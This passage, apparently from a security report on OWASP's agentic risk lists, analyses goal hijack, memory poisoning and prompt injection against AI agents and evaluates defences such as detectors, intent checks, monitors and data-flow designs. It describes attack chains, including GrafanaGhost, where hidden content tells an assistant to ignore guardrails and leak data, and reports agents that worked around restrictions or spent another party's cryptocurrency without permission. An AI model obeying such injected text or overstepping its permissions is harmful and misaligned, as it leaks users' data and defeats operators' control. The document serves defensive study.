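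No agent in this example has to adopt a new goal. Each is trying to protect the network and responds roughly as its designers intended it to respond to a real alert. If an attacker injected the alert, ASI01 could describe how the first agent went wrong, but it would be a poor description of the shutdown that followed.

Adding agents may give little extra protection against such errors if they all rely on the same memory. Suppose a false claim has to pass four agents, and each has a 50% chance of catching it. If their checks are independent, the claim gets past all four about 6% of the time. If all four check it against the same poisoned memory, they may all make the same mistake, and its chance of getting past them could be close to 50%.

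A person at the end of the chain may have the same difficulty. In Sotiropoulos's example of human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09), a Copilot assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because the assistant has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry influenced that check, and the worker, relying on the same bad information, approves a fraudulent payment.

There is less evidence for these multi-agent attacks than for injections against a single agent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues named no incident for ASI07 or ASI08 when they launched the list, and OWASP's scenarios for T12 don't include success rates. Agents are known to follow instructions in text they read and to reuse each other's output, but it is much less certain how often an attack survives several such steps in a working system.

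### Where goal hijack ends and memory poisoning begins

Indusface and Galileo classify content planted in advance as goal hijack (ASI01) and corrupted storage as memory and context poisoning (ASI06). The supplier's document fits both categories because the attacker planted it in advance and the assistant saved part of it.

On the first day, it isn't clear whether the assistant has been redirected. If its software routinely saves notes on every document, the assistant has done its normal job with false information. If the document told it to save the note, the attacker has already made it do something the employee didn't request, which could count as a small goal hijack. A week later, the assistant sends the report to the consultant as well as the team. ASI01 now applies because the note has changed what the assistant does with the employee's request, and ASI06 also applies because the change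 came from corrupted memory.

This also explains why people disagree about whether goal hijacking or memory poisoning comes first. Adversa AI calls memory poisoning one of the "pathways to achieving goal hijack", which describes the second day. In Velida's account, a hijacked agent goes on to poison its context, which describes the first day if the document told the assistant to save the note. In a single attack, a goal hijack can create a poisoned memory that later causes another hijack.

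ASI06 mainly describes where the attacker's text persists, and ASI01 describes how that text redirects the agent. Small changes to the example show how one can occur without the other.

| What happens | ASI01 | ASI06 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends a report to the consultant during the first task and saves nothing | Yes | Only if the context window counts as memory |
| It saves the note and sends the consultant a report a week later | Yes | Yes |
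| It saves a false bank account for the supplier and pays an invoice into it a week later | Doubtful, because its task is still to pay the supplier | Yes |
| It saves nothing, but finds the document again a week later and follows it | Yes | Yes, if it found the document in a store that it searches for context |

The first row blurs the boundary between ASI01 and ASI06 because Sotiropoulos counts the context window under ASI06. The post on DEV Community gives a more useful test for tool results. It acknowledges the overlap with ASI01 but assigns a poisoned result to ASI06 when the agent's software has cached or saved it. By that test, the first row falls only under ASI01.

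In the third row, a check for ASI01 that compares the assistant's actions with its goal might find nothing wrong, because the employee asked the assistant to pay the supplier and it is making a payment in the supplier's name. The account is wrong, but the assistant has no reason to question it unless it checks the account against another source.

The label also affects how a team cleans up after an attack. If the team treats the incident purely as a goal hijack, it may delete the supplier's document but leave the note, so the next report goes to the consultant too. If it sees only memory poisoning, it may delete just the note, and the assistant could read the document and save the instruction again. The team also has to check whether the assistant copied the instruction into other notes or passed it to another agent. The ASI06 draft lists incomplete rollbacks as one cause of later drift,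 because an agent can keep working from whatever false information remains.

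## Defences the goal hijack entry recommends

OWASP recommends some measures in ASI01 that would help against any prompt injection, and others that apply only to software with a goal. Velida quotes or describes nine of them.

| Measure in ASI01 | Specific to goals? |
|---|---|
| Treat all natural-language input as untrusted and apply the LLM01:2025 safeguards | No |
| Give tools the least privilege they need, and require human approval for high-impact or goal-changing actions | Partly |
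| Lock system prompts and control changes to them | Yes |
| Check user and agent intent before high-impact or goal-changing actions | Yes |
| Consider an "intent capsule", a signed record of the goal and its limits | Yes |
| Clean connected data sources, such as emails and files | No |
| Log activity, track the active goal and alert on deviations | Yes |
| Run tests that try to override the goal, and check that the agent recovers | Partly |
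| Include agents in the organisation's insider threat programme | No |

The general measures are mostly meant to keep hostile text away from the agent, while the goal-specific ones check for changes in what the agent is doing in case some gets through. Checking for these changes fits the view of OWASP's lead for the ASI01 entry, who wrote in Zenity's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that attackers' underlying aim is to redirect behaviour.

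### Filtering what the agent reads

OWASP tells developers to apply the older safeguards and to clean every connected data source, including calendar invitations, web pages and messages from other agents. It suggests scanning for text that resembles known injections and using content disarm and reconstruction, which strips out anything the agent could read as an instruction.

Strict filtering was fairly easy for Velida's health-data agent. Its tools accept only valid dates and return at most 50 records per page. They also return structured data with no free text, so nobody can hide an instruction in a field such as the name of a heart-rate entry. An email assistant can't exclude free text, because that is what the employee wants it to summarise.

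Such an assistant needs an injection detector, which can mistake useful text for an attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a detector called PIGuard with an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Fewer than 10% of the attacks in a fixed set worked without PIGuard, and it blocked all of them. But with PIGuard, the agent completed 54.4% of harmless tasks, down from 89.5%, and new attacks that the benchmark generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

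LatticeFlow AI's tests for agents on Anthropic's managed service show that a filtering requirement can mean little in practice. One test for user input checks whether the system prompt tells the agent to treat that input as untrusted, but this is just another instruction to the model the attacker is trying to fool. The test for tool output always fails because the service gives developers no way to add validation at that point.

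### Least privilege and least agency

In ASI01, OWASP recommends least privilege to limit the damage from a successful hijack. All of Velida's tools are read-only, so a hijacked agent couldn't change or delete health records, but it could still give the user bad health advice.

Least privilege limits what an agent can access. OWASP's principle of least agency also limits how much the agent decides for itself. ThreatLocker, a security vendor, describes it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value. In practice, this means restricting what the agent can call and under what conditions, as well as what it can do without oversight.

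Under least privilege, a team might give the office assistant access to one mailbox instead of every mailbox in the company. Under least agency, the team might also notice that summarising a thread always takes the same three steps, and have an ordinary program carry them out. The model would only write the summary. A hostile email could still distort that summary, but it couldn't make the assistant search for old attachments or send anything.

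ThreatLocker argues that limiting the possible damage in advance is more reliable than trying to catch every bad input. OWASP's 2026 LLM top ten similarly advises developers to assume that injections will succeed. Limiting the damage in advance is difficult because it requires knowing what the agent will need.

*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system that would enforce such limits. Each agent would have to declare its task in a manifest before starting. The system would then grant only the capabilities that task requires, and the agent couldn't give itself more while running. This works if someone can predict what a task requires, but many tasks become clear only as the agent works on them.

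In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on 60 open-ended tasks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday chores. One defence, Tool Filter, chose the tools for each task at the start and removed the rest. With GPT-4o, this cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 53% to 8%, because the filter often removed tools that turned out to be essential later.

Another defence, Progent, updates permissions as the agent works. It did slightly worse than Tool Filter with GPT-4o, at 7%, but much better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 25%. Li and colleagues found that it struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful.

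### Locked system prompts

OWASP recommends stating goal priorities and permitted actions explicitly in the system prompt, then locking the prompt so that any change must go through configuration management and human approval. Ordinary software can reliably compare the prompt in use with the version that people approved.

Velida's agent loads its prompt once, at startup, from a configuration service that only administrators can edit. User input and tool output cannot alter the stored prompt, and an audit log records every change.

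Most of the attacks described so far don't change the stored prompt, though, because they only add competing text to the model's input. Locking the prompt would help more against an attack like MemoryTrap, where poisoned memories became part of Claude Code's system prompt.

Explicit priorities might have helped Howe's invoice agent, whose operator wanted both speed and a spending limit. A prompt that ranked the limit above speed would have made the agent harder to persuade, but the agent would still have had to follow it. A limit in the payment software would apply whatever the model decided. The negative rules that Velida suggests for system prompts, such as "You cannot modify data", also depend on the model following them. Velida's own agent has read-only tools, so it could not modify data even if it ignored that rule.

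### Checking intent before an action

OWASP also recommends a run-time check before any high-impact or goal-changing action. In the text that Velida quotes, it tells developers to "validate both user intent and agent intent". A person, a policy engine or the platform's guardrails should confirm anything the agent proposes outside the original task. The system should pause or block any unexpected change of goal and record it.

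Checking the user's intent presumably means making sure the request is genuine and allowed, which matters when the attacker is the user. Checking the agent's intent means comparing its proposed action with the task it received.

Some of these checks don't require anyone to work out what the agent intends. For example, a rule that someone must approve every payment works the same way whether the agent is hijacked, mistaken or right. Auth0, an identity company, uses "intent gate" to mean a second check before actions such as moving money or deleting records. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) uses the same term for a component that enforces each tool's permissions before a call.

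Comparing an agent's action with the meaning of a request is harder, especially when the request is vague. An email to a stranger stands out if an employee asked for a summary of one thread, but it may be part of the job if the employee said "deal with my inbox".

Vague requests also make the attack easier. *AutoDojo* sorted user tasks by how much they left for the agent to decide. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time for the most open requests, 23.2% for partly open ones and 13.9% for fully specified ones. The order was generally the same with prompt-based defences and filters.

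The attacker's text can also mislead a model that checks the agent's actions. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to download a dataset by following instructions in a document. The agent has already downloaded the file when it reads an injected instruction to open ten terminals. The checking model sees the same page, treats the instruction as part of the download process and approves the action.

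To keep an attacker from influencing the checking model through the page, a developer could show the model only the user's request and the proposed action. But without the page, the model would have trouble distinguishing an unnecessary step from one the page requires.

A check that recognised every injected instruction would still miss false information. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) discusses a defence called Task Shield, which extracts instructions from the text and scores whether each one contributes to the user's objectives. Suppose an agent is choosing a software package and reads an attacker's false claim about a competing product. The claim isn't an instruction, so Task Shield extracts nothing. Installing the attacker's package then appears to serve the user's goal, so it passes the check.

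The paper also quotes the principle behind another defence, AIRGuard: "untrusted resources may inform reasoning, but they must not authorize side effects". The attack is consistent with this principle, because the false claim informs the agent's reasoning while the user's own request authorises the installation. The supplier's false bank account in the earlier memory example would pass an intent check for the same reason.

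Some researchers examine the internal activity of the agent's model instead of having another model read the text. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a monitor trained on this activity to distinguish tool calls that obeyed an injection from all other calls. The other calls included those made after the agent had seen an injection and ignored it, so the monitor had to detect more than the presence of an injection.

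On AgentDojo tasks that were new to the monitor, it cut the attack success rate against the open-weight model gpt-oss from 28.5% to 17.5%. The agent completed about two-thirds of harmless tasks with or without the monitor. The lower attack success rate is useful, but most of the attacks that worked without the monitor still worked with it.

### The intent capsule

OWASP is more tentative about the intent capsule, a signed record that binds the declared goal, its constraints and its context to each cycle of the agent's work. It calls the capsule "an emerging pattern" and suggests only that developers "evaluate" it. Velida explains that the capsule becomes invalid if the goal drifts during a task.

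For the office assistant, the software might record the request to summarise the thread and a rule against sending messages, then sign the record. Before each new step, it would verify the signature to check that nobody had changed the record since the employee made the request, then compare the proposed action with the record.

However, a hijacked assistant can start collecting old attachments while the record still contains the original request. The signature remains valid, so a separate check has to detect that the action doesn't match the request. If that check uses a model to interpret the goal, it has the same weaknesses as any other intent check.

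The capsule would be more useful if its signed record included the plan and the attacker edited stored files, as in the plan injection experiments by Patlan and colleagues. But agents often need to revise their plans, and software that automatically signs each revision will also sign one that came from a hostile web page.

In *EP Bounded Execution*, a draft proposal for an internet standard, Schrock (2026) argues that treating a goal, a generated plan or a signature as open-ended authority removes the boundary that a gate should enforce. Schrock proposes signing a closed set of actions instead, along with their order, a time limit and a maximum number of attempts. Before each action, the software checks only whether that exact action is allowed at that point. No model has to interpret a goal, but someone has to list the permitted actions in advance.

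Purchases suit this approach because their limits are concrete. Another draft, hosted by the internet standards body IETF, describes signed limits on which merchants an agent may use, what it may buy, whom it may pay and how much it may spend. An ordinary program can check all of these limits. A list of approved payees might also catch the supplier's false bank account, if the list included account numbers.

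According to the draft, such limits don't make the agent's action depend on conditions at the time it acts. For example, an agent might have valid permission to buy a replacement part that the company no longer needs.

### Monitoring the goal and the cost of false alarms

For attacks that get past these checks, OWASP recommends logging and continuous monitoring. It advises organisations to establish a baseline for the agent's goal and tool use, track "a stable identifier for the active goal where feasible", and raise an alert when something deviates from that baseline.

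An identifier links each action to the goal it was supposed to serve, which helps an investigator reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't detect a hijack by itself. If the office assistant starts collecting attachments, the software will log those actions under the identifier for summarising the thread unless something detects the change.

Velida suggests two simple comparisons. If the agent usually makes one to three tool calls per turn, more than ten could trigger an alert. The system could also compare the topic of the agent's answer with that of the user's question. Both would catch some crude attacks, but an agent that sends a single email to an attacker could stay within the usual number of calls and still produce a relevant summary.

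*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter audit rule for ASI01, with three conditions. The agent's current goal must differ from the original prompt or go beyond its scope. The change must come from an untrusted input, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent. The agent's later decisions and actions must follow from the changed goal. The rule would distinguish a hijack from an ordinary mistake, but only if the logs record where the agent's information came from and how it led to each action.

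Agents also depart from what the user wants without an attacker. *AgentTracer* (2026) tested a user-intent check on 394 steps from 100 tasks with no injections. The check flagged 38 steps, none of which involved an attack. Manual review found that 25 were real departures from what the user wanted and 13 were false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 3.5% across the 369 legitimate steps.

A monitor with a low false-alarm rate per step can still interrupt many harmless tasks. If its errors are independent, the formula for repeated injections also gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task. For a 20-step task and a 1% rate, that chance is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. At *AgentTracer*'s rate of 3.5%, it would be about 51%. To interrupt only 1% of harmless 20-step tasks, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step.

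Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 such tasks and one of them contains an attack. A monitor that catches the attack but has a 1% false-alarm rate would also interrupt about 180 harmless tasks. A person who has to review every interruption may start approving them without much thought. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls this confirmation fatigue.

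Real errors aren't always independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested injection detectors on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, whose tasks take about 3.5 steps on average. The last column shows the formula's result for a task of that length.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks stopped | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% |
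| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% |

The formula works well for Wolf Defender and ProtectAI v2 but overestimates the damage from PIGuard, probably because PIGuard's errors clustered in fewer tasks. A task can be stopped only once, even if several of its outputs are flagged.

A detector's results on ordinary text also don't reliably predict how it will behave in an agent. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of those from another benchmark. Teams should therefore test a detector on the outputs of their own tools.

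However, a detector can raise few false alarms and still let many attacks through. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. But when Li and colleagues used Prompt Guard 2 to protect GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 38% without it.

The harm an error causes also depends on the response to it. *AgentTracer* attributes an abnormal action to an injection only if it can trace a path from that action back to an outside source, so an isolated false alarm does little harm. OWASP recommends pausing or blocking the agent on any unexpected goal shift, so the same false alarm would stop a legitimate task.

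OWASP also recommends regular tests in which people try to override the agent's goal and then check that it recovers. Velida suggests steering the agent off topic over several turns, planting instructions in the data its tools return, and checking that it behaves normally on the turn after a detected attack. An agent with long-term memory also needs testing in later sessions, because a malicious note in its memory may not affect anything until then.

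ASI01's last measure is to include agents in the organisation's insider threat programme. Authorised users may try to extract data they shouldn't see, so Velida recommends comparing each user's identity with how they use the agent.

### Designs that fix the plan or control the data flow

Some researchers have designed agents in which untrusted text can't choose the actions. These designs rely on ordinary software outside the model, so they avoid the limit on training that Pant and colleagues proved.

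Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built one called FIDES. Its software labels every piece of data by whether it is trustworthy and who may see it. Suppose a user asks FIDES to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

1. The planning model calls the tool that reads emails. The software stores their untrusted text and gives the planning model only a reference to it.
2. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to write the summary. The software stores the result as untrusted text too.
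3. The planning model calls the messaging tool and passes it a reference to the summary. The software allows this because no untrusted text influenced the decision to send a message.

A hostile email can influence the summary, but the planning model never reads the email, so it can't follow an instruction there to send files elsewhere.

Other tasks depend on what the emails contain. If the user wants FIDES to schedule a meeting only when someone has asked for one, the separate model can return just a yes or no. An attacker might change the answer but can't fit a new instruction into it.

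Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. But FIDES completed an average of 50% of harmless tasks across the benchmark's four environments, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent.

The ordinary agent completed 42% of tasks under the same policies, so FIDES recovered some of the performance lost to them. It did better with a stronger model, completing 41% of tasks in the travel environment with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Some other failures were intended. For example, many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent.

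The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that only change text, which Costa and colleagues don't count as successful injections. For example, a hostile email could make the separate model produce an empty summary, which the agent would send. This could hide an urgent message from a user. They also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) addresses attacks through those descriptions. Its defence, Tool-Guard, plans in isolation and checks that the proposed action fits the task. On travel tasks with GPT-4o, Tool-Guard cut the attack success rate from 85% to 0%. The agent completed 65% of harmless tasks with or without it. Under attack, the agent completed 55% of its tasks with Tool-Guard and 20% without.

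Repeating the user's request didn't help in the same test, as the attack success rate rose from 60% to 75%. Jiang and colleagues had found that such reminders work much better against gradual drift than against added tasks. Without defences, the attack success rate for GPT-4o ranged from 60% to 90% across the comparisons, so only large differences mean much.

Fixing the plan works best when the agent can plan the whole task in advance. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan, so the benchmark favours designs that forbid revision. Their own tasks all require revision and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first.

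| Defence | What it does | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 63% | 31% |
| Tool Filter | Selects tools at the start | 8% | 4% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks proposed changes to it | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% |

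CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo and kept the agent useful. But it completed none of the open-ended tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its perfect security there is of little use. DRIFT kept more than half of GPT-4o's usefulness by allowing some changes to the plan.

Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, offered a better balance between usefulness and security. It completed 55% of harmless tasks, and 9% of attacks succeeded. Such training doesn't guarantee protection. The attacks in this test were also fairly simple, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they are relatively weak against the latest models, so the figures for lost usefulness are more informative than those for security.

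They also told the agents to complete every task without asking for confirmation, because agents often stopped to ask before an unexpected step. OWASP recommends asking for confirmation when an unexpected step is outside the original task. If a person had been available to answer, agents using some of these defences might have completed more tasks, but with more interruptions.

For a task like paying a known bill, a team can fix the steps in advance and lose little. For open-ended work, it has to accept more failed tasks, more requests for approval or more risk. The principle of least agency favours making as much of the work as possible predictable.

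### The new guide and the Agent Control Standard

ASI01 lists a few measures developers can take against one risk. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026, covers an agent's whole life cycle, including architecture, access controls, runtime protection, supply chain security and testing. That scope suits defences like FIDES, which a team has to choose when it designs the agent and can't easily add later as an alert.

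The Agent Control Standard (ACS) addresses the narrower practical problem of how to attach checks to agents from different suppliers. It launched in May 2026 and became part of OWASP's project in September. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose "hooks" and how safety policies can work through them. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials and a similar purpose.

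A hook is a point where the agent's software pauses and passes control to another program. According to the launch statement on Business Wire, ACS triggers a hook when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. A policy then allows, denies or modifies the action before it takes effect.

Pillar Security, a vendor that contributed to ACS, says that a separate "Guardian Agent" receives the tool's name, its arguments, the relevant identity and the earlier turns. The Guardian Agent can ask about an action or defer it. Many coding agents and frameworks already have hooks, and ACS is meant to give them a common format so a company can write a policy once and use it with several agents.

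For the office assistant, a hook before the email tool could stop a message to a stranger. A hook on memory could catch the false note about the consultant when the assistant tries to save it, a week before it causes harm. Pillar Security also lists a hook for the agent's response, where a policy could have checked for the image address that leaked data in EchoLeak.

The hooks make it possible to check actions, but someone still has to write a policy for detecting bad ones. If the Guardian Agent is a language model that reads the earlier turns, those turns may include the attacker's text, as they did when the checking model approved the ten terminals. A fixed rule avoids that problem but may block legitimate work.

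Support is also incomplete. Only the third version on the ACS roadmap adds the ability to deny and modify actions through two common protocols, A2A and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools.

Version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard has a mandatory core and optional profiles. Cryptographic signatures, which an intent capsule would need, are optional. Field-level provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from, is also optional. It would help a policy block actions that depend on text from an untrusted source, as FIDES does. Two agents can therefore both conform to the standard even if only one can provide the policy with the origin of an instruction.

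## What the goal hijack entry adds to the prompt injection entry

Only four of the nine measures in ASI01 deal specifically with goals. OWASP had already recommended several of the others under LLM01:2025, including least privilege and human approval. A separate entry is therefore useful only if it describes attacks that the older one doesn't cover, or helps developers find defences they would otherwise overlook.

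### The two entries side by side

| | LLM01:2025, prompt injection | ASI01, goal hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model's behaviour or output | The agent's objectives, choice of tasks or decisions |
| Ways in | User prompts, and content such as websites and files | The same, plus tool outputs and forged messages between agents |
| Duration | Not specified | Several steps, as OWASP describes it |
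| Harm | Leaked data, biased answers, access to functions, commands in connected systems, manipulated decisions | Harmful actions that serve the attacker, such as sending out private data |
| Controls | Filters, least privilege, human approval, adversarial tests | The LLM01 safeguards, plus locked prompts, intent checks and goal monitoring |
| Evidence | Practitioners' votes and sample attacks | Expert review and EchoLeak |
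| Attacker required | No | Yes |

OWASP distinguishes the entries mainly by how far an attack reaches. LLM01 covers attacks that change the model's response, while ASI01 covers attacks that redirect an agent over several steps.

The impacts that OWASP lists under LLM01:2025 already go beyond a changed response and include unauthorised access to functions, commands run in connected systems and manipulation of important decisions. In that entry's customer support example, the chatbot takes several steps, searching private data stores and then sending emails. EchoLeak, OWASP's example for ASI01, took one question and one answer. If the number of steps distinguished the two entries, each example would belong under the other entry.

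The remaining difference is one of emphasis. OWASP describes a manipulated decision as one possible result of an injection in LLM01:2025, whereas in ASI01 it treats the agent's decisions as the target and tells developers to monitor them.

The entries also differ on whether there has to be an attacker. LLM01:2025 includes an applicant who accidentally triggers a hidden instruction in a job advert, which is a prompt injection but not a goal hijack, because there is no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine describes the 2026 edition as covering input from legitimate users as well as malicious ones.

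In August 2026, OWASP extended its prompt injection entry to cover much of what had seemed to distinguish ASI01. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, LLM01:2026 also covers injections that persist in memory and the damage they can do through agents. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* similarly describes agents as turning a manipulated output into a real action.

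In the same edition, OWASP drew a boundary between its two lists for the first time. Invicti reports that the LLM top ten covers a model used as a component of an application. The agentic top ten covers a model that takes actions, calls tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems. OWASP says the lists are complementary and that neither is enough alone.

This boundary classifies applications, so the same hostile sentence can fall on either side of it, depending on which application receives it. It also gives different answers from the threat guide's question about whether an agent independently determines its steps. A chatbot that follows a fixed script but can issue refunds and remember customers would probably count as an actor, but its developers would not reach T6 by answering the threat guide's question.

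### Reasons for a separate entry

"Prompt injection" describes how the attacker got in, and the result could be a rude answer to a customer or a week of reports sent to an outsider. "Goal hijack" adds that the agent was pursuing someone else's goal, which gives an incident team good reason to review everything the agent did after reading the hostile text.

The name "goal hijack" also suggests checking whether the agent is still pursuing its intended goal. To do this, a team first has to write down what the agent is supposed to do. It can then compare the agent's plans and actions with that description, even if nobody knows how the attacker got in. A team that thinks only about injection will instead test whether hostile text gets past its filters and whether the model obeys it.

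Some experimental evidence suggests that changed goals need their own defences. Jiang and colleagues found that reminding GPT-5.1 of the user's request helped against gradual drift but hardly at all against added tasks. A developer who calls both "prompt injection" could easily expect the reminder to work against both.

But OWASP defines ASI01 broadly enough to include both attacks too, so a developer who files them under "goal hijack" could make the same mistake. The result supports a narrow entry on planning, closer to T6, more than it supports ASI01 as it stands.

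Another argument is that attackers can redirect an agent without anything most people would call a prompt. They might forge a message from another agent or, as Patlan and colleagues did, edit the file that holds the agent's plan. The staff responsible for message systems and file permissions may not read an entry called "Prompt Injection".

This argument is weaker as a matter of definition, because a forged message or an edited plan changes the agent's behaviour only once the model reads it, and on a broad reading LLM01 covers any such text. In practice, though, authentication or access control could stop these attacks before the model reads anything. ASI01 is useful here if it gets the people responsible for those controls to consider these attacks.

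### Reasons against one

Goal hijack (ASI01) looks like an agentic variation of prompt injection (LLM01). The two entries have the same underlying cause, and the first measure in ASI01 refers developers to the LLM01 safeguards. When OWASP (2025) launched the agentic top ten, it presented the list as a guide to the "unique risks" of autonomous agents. Its threat guide more carefully describes agentic threats as "either new or agentic variations of existing threats".

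OWASP doesn't give every variation its own entry. The threat guide notes that retrieval-augmented generation exposes agents to knowledge poisoning and indirect injection, but OWASP leaves these to the LLM top ten because it considers them basic problems of language models. By the same reasoning, OWASP could have left goal hijack under LLM01. Its best defense of the separate entry is probably that planning is a core capability of agents that many simpler applications lack.

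The LLM top ten also has an entry on excessive agency, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as a weakness that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. Its main causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Since LLM01 already covers how hostile text changes what the model does, and the excessive agency entry covers why that change can cause damage, ASI01 adds only the change in the agent's plan that comes between them.

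Developers can do a lot about agents without considering that part. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, summarises the advice of Steve Wilson, who co-led the 2026 edition:

- give the agent read-only tools instead of general connectors
- run its requests under the user's own limited identity
- put a policy check between the model and other systems
- require human approval for anything that is hard to reverse

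None of these requires a record of the agent's goal. Constantin points out that Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and advises readers to keep both roles in mind.

### GrafanaGhost, an incident with both labels

Grafana, a tool companies use to monitor their computer systems, includes an AI assistant. OWASP (2026) lists GrafanaGhost, a flaw in Grafana, under both prompt injection and goal hijack in its *GenAI Exploit Round-up Report Q1 2026*.

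Noma Security discovered the flaw. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* describes an attack that chains several bypasses to steal data silently. SecurityWeek outlines how it works:

1. The attacker crafts a path that points to an outside resource, and Grafana processes it in a log entry.
2. A prompt hidden in the outside content tells the AI assistant to ignore its guardrails and display an image from an outside server.
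3. The request for the image carries private data to that server.

CyberScoop says the attack needs no user interaction, but SecurityWeek says it starts when a user interacts with a log entry. Both can be true if the victim only has to use the product normally, as with EchoLeak.

Grafana has since fixed the flaw, according to the OECD's *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026). The researchers told eSecurity Planet that they had not seen attackers exploit it (*GrafanaGhost Flaw Allows Silent Data Exfiltration*). Like EchoLeak, it is therefore an example of what an attacker could have done.

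A defender learns from the prompt injection label that the hostile instruction came from outside content. A third label, improper output handling, may be the most useful for stopping the leak. Invicti reports that the 2026 version of that entry explicitly covers software that automatically loads outside resources mentioned in a model's output. Blocking those images would stop this leak whatever the assistant was trying to do.

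The goal hijack label adds less. A defender who followed it would compare the assistant's actions with its task, but an assistant in a monitoring tool may have good reasons to display an image. The researchers advised companies to consider indirect injection, tool calls, retrieval and the movement of data between systems, which covers GrafanaGhost well without mentioning a goal.

If every successful injection against an agent gets both labels, an analyst learns from "ASI01" only that the target was an agent. The label would be more informative if OWASP reserved it for attacks that changed what the agent planned to do. Shadowleak would still qualify, but EchoLeak and probably GrafanaGhost would not.

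Labelling by both lists helps readers who use only one of them find relevant cases. In its round-up for July to September 2026, OWASP still aligns every case with both the LLM and the agentic top ten.

### When an agent goes wrong without an attacker

An agent can also depart from what people want without any hostile text. OWASP covers this under deceptive or misaligned behaviour (T7) and rogue agents (ASI10), but it mentions prompt injection as a possible cause in both entries. A defender who sees only the agent's actions may not know which entry applies.

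In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around restrictions instead of stopping. OpenAI disclosed seven incidents of misaligned behaviour, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026). In one, a research model spent another party's test cryptocurrency to deploy a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

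A goal monitor might raise the same alarm for these actions as for a hijack, even though the agent's goal may not have changed. An agent that works around a restriction could still be pursuing its assigned task, using means its operator never approved.

The distinction affects how a team should respond. After a hijack, the team has to trace and remove the hostile text. If there was no attacker, there is no such text to find, and the team needs to look at the agent's permissions, instructions or training. Mistaking a hijack for a model fault may be worse, because the team could leave a hostile email in the mailbox. The audit rule in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* avoids this confusion by requiring evidence that an untrusted source caused the change.

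Ordinary errors can also look like goal hijacking, even though the agent is still trying to do its job. In an example from Invicti, an assistant that reports problems in a company's code invents a security flaw and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it.

An agent can also do serious harm while following its user's goal exactly. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes a breach of Mexican government agencies covered in an OWASP incident report. The attackers used tools such as Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and exploit development. The campaign exposed about 150 GB of sensitive data. This was not goal hijacking, because the malicious goal came from the users themselves.

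### Harm from a single ordinary request

A harmful plan that follows from an innocent-sounding request is harder to classify. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues from a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gives an example. A user asks to sync customer account data to a cloud reporting service because the board wants to see live figures on personal devices before a meeting.

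A coordinating model splits the job into extracting the records, reformatting them and publishing them with automatic updates. Each step is routine, but together they put customers' personal data in an outside workspace without the approval that company policy requires.

Ahad and colleagues treat the user as an attacker who has ordinary access and cannot plant text anywhere else. But an honest employee in a hurry could send the same request and get the same plan.

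The researchers tested 14 requests that a language model had written to sound legitimate. Ten of them, or 71%, led to plans that broke policy, even though each step passed six families of safety classifiers. With a weaker coordinating model, the rate fell to 36%, so in this test better planning led to more policy violations.

Ahad and colleagues measure how well a plan evades such classifiers with a fragmentation score:

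FS = 1 − (highest harm score that any classifier gives any step)

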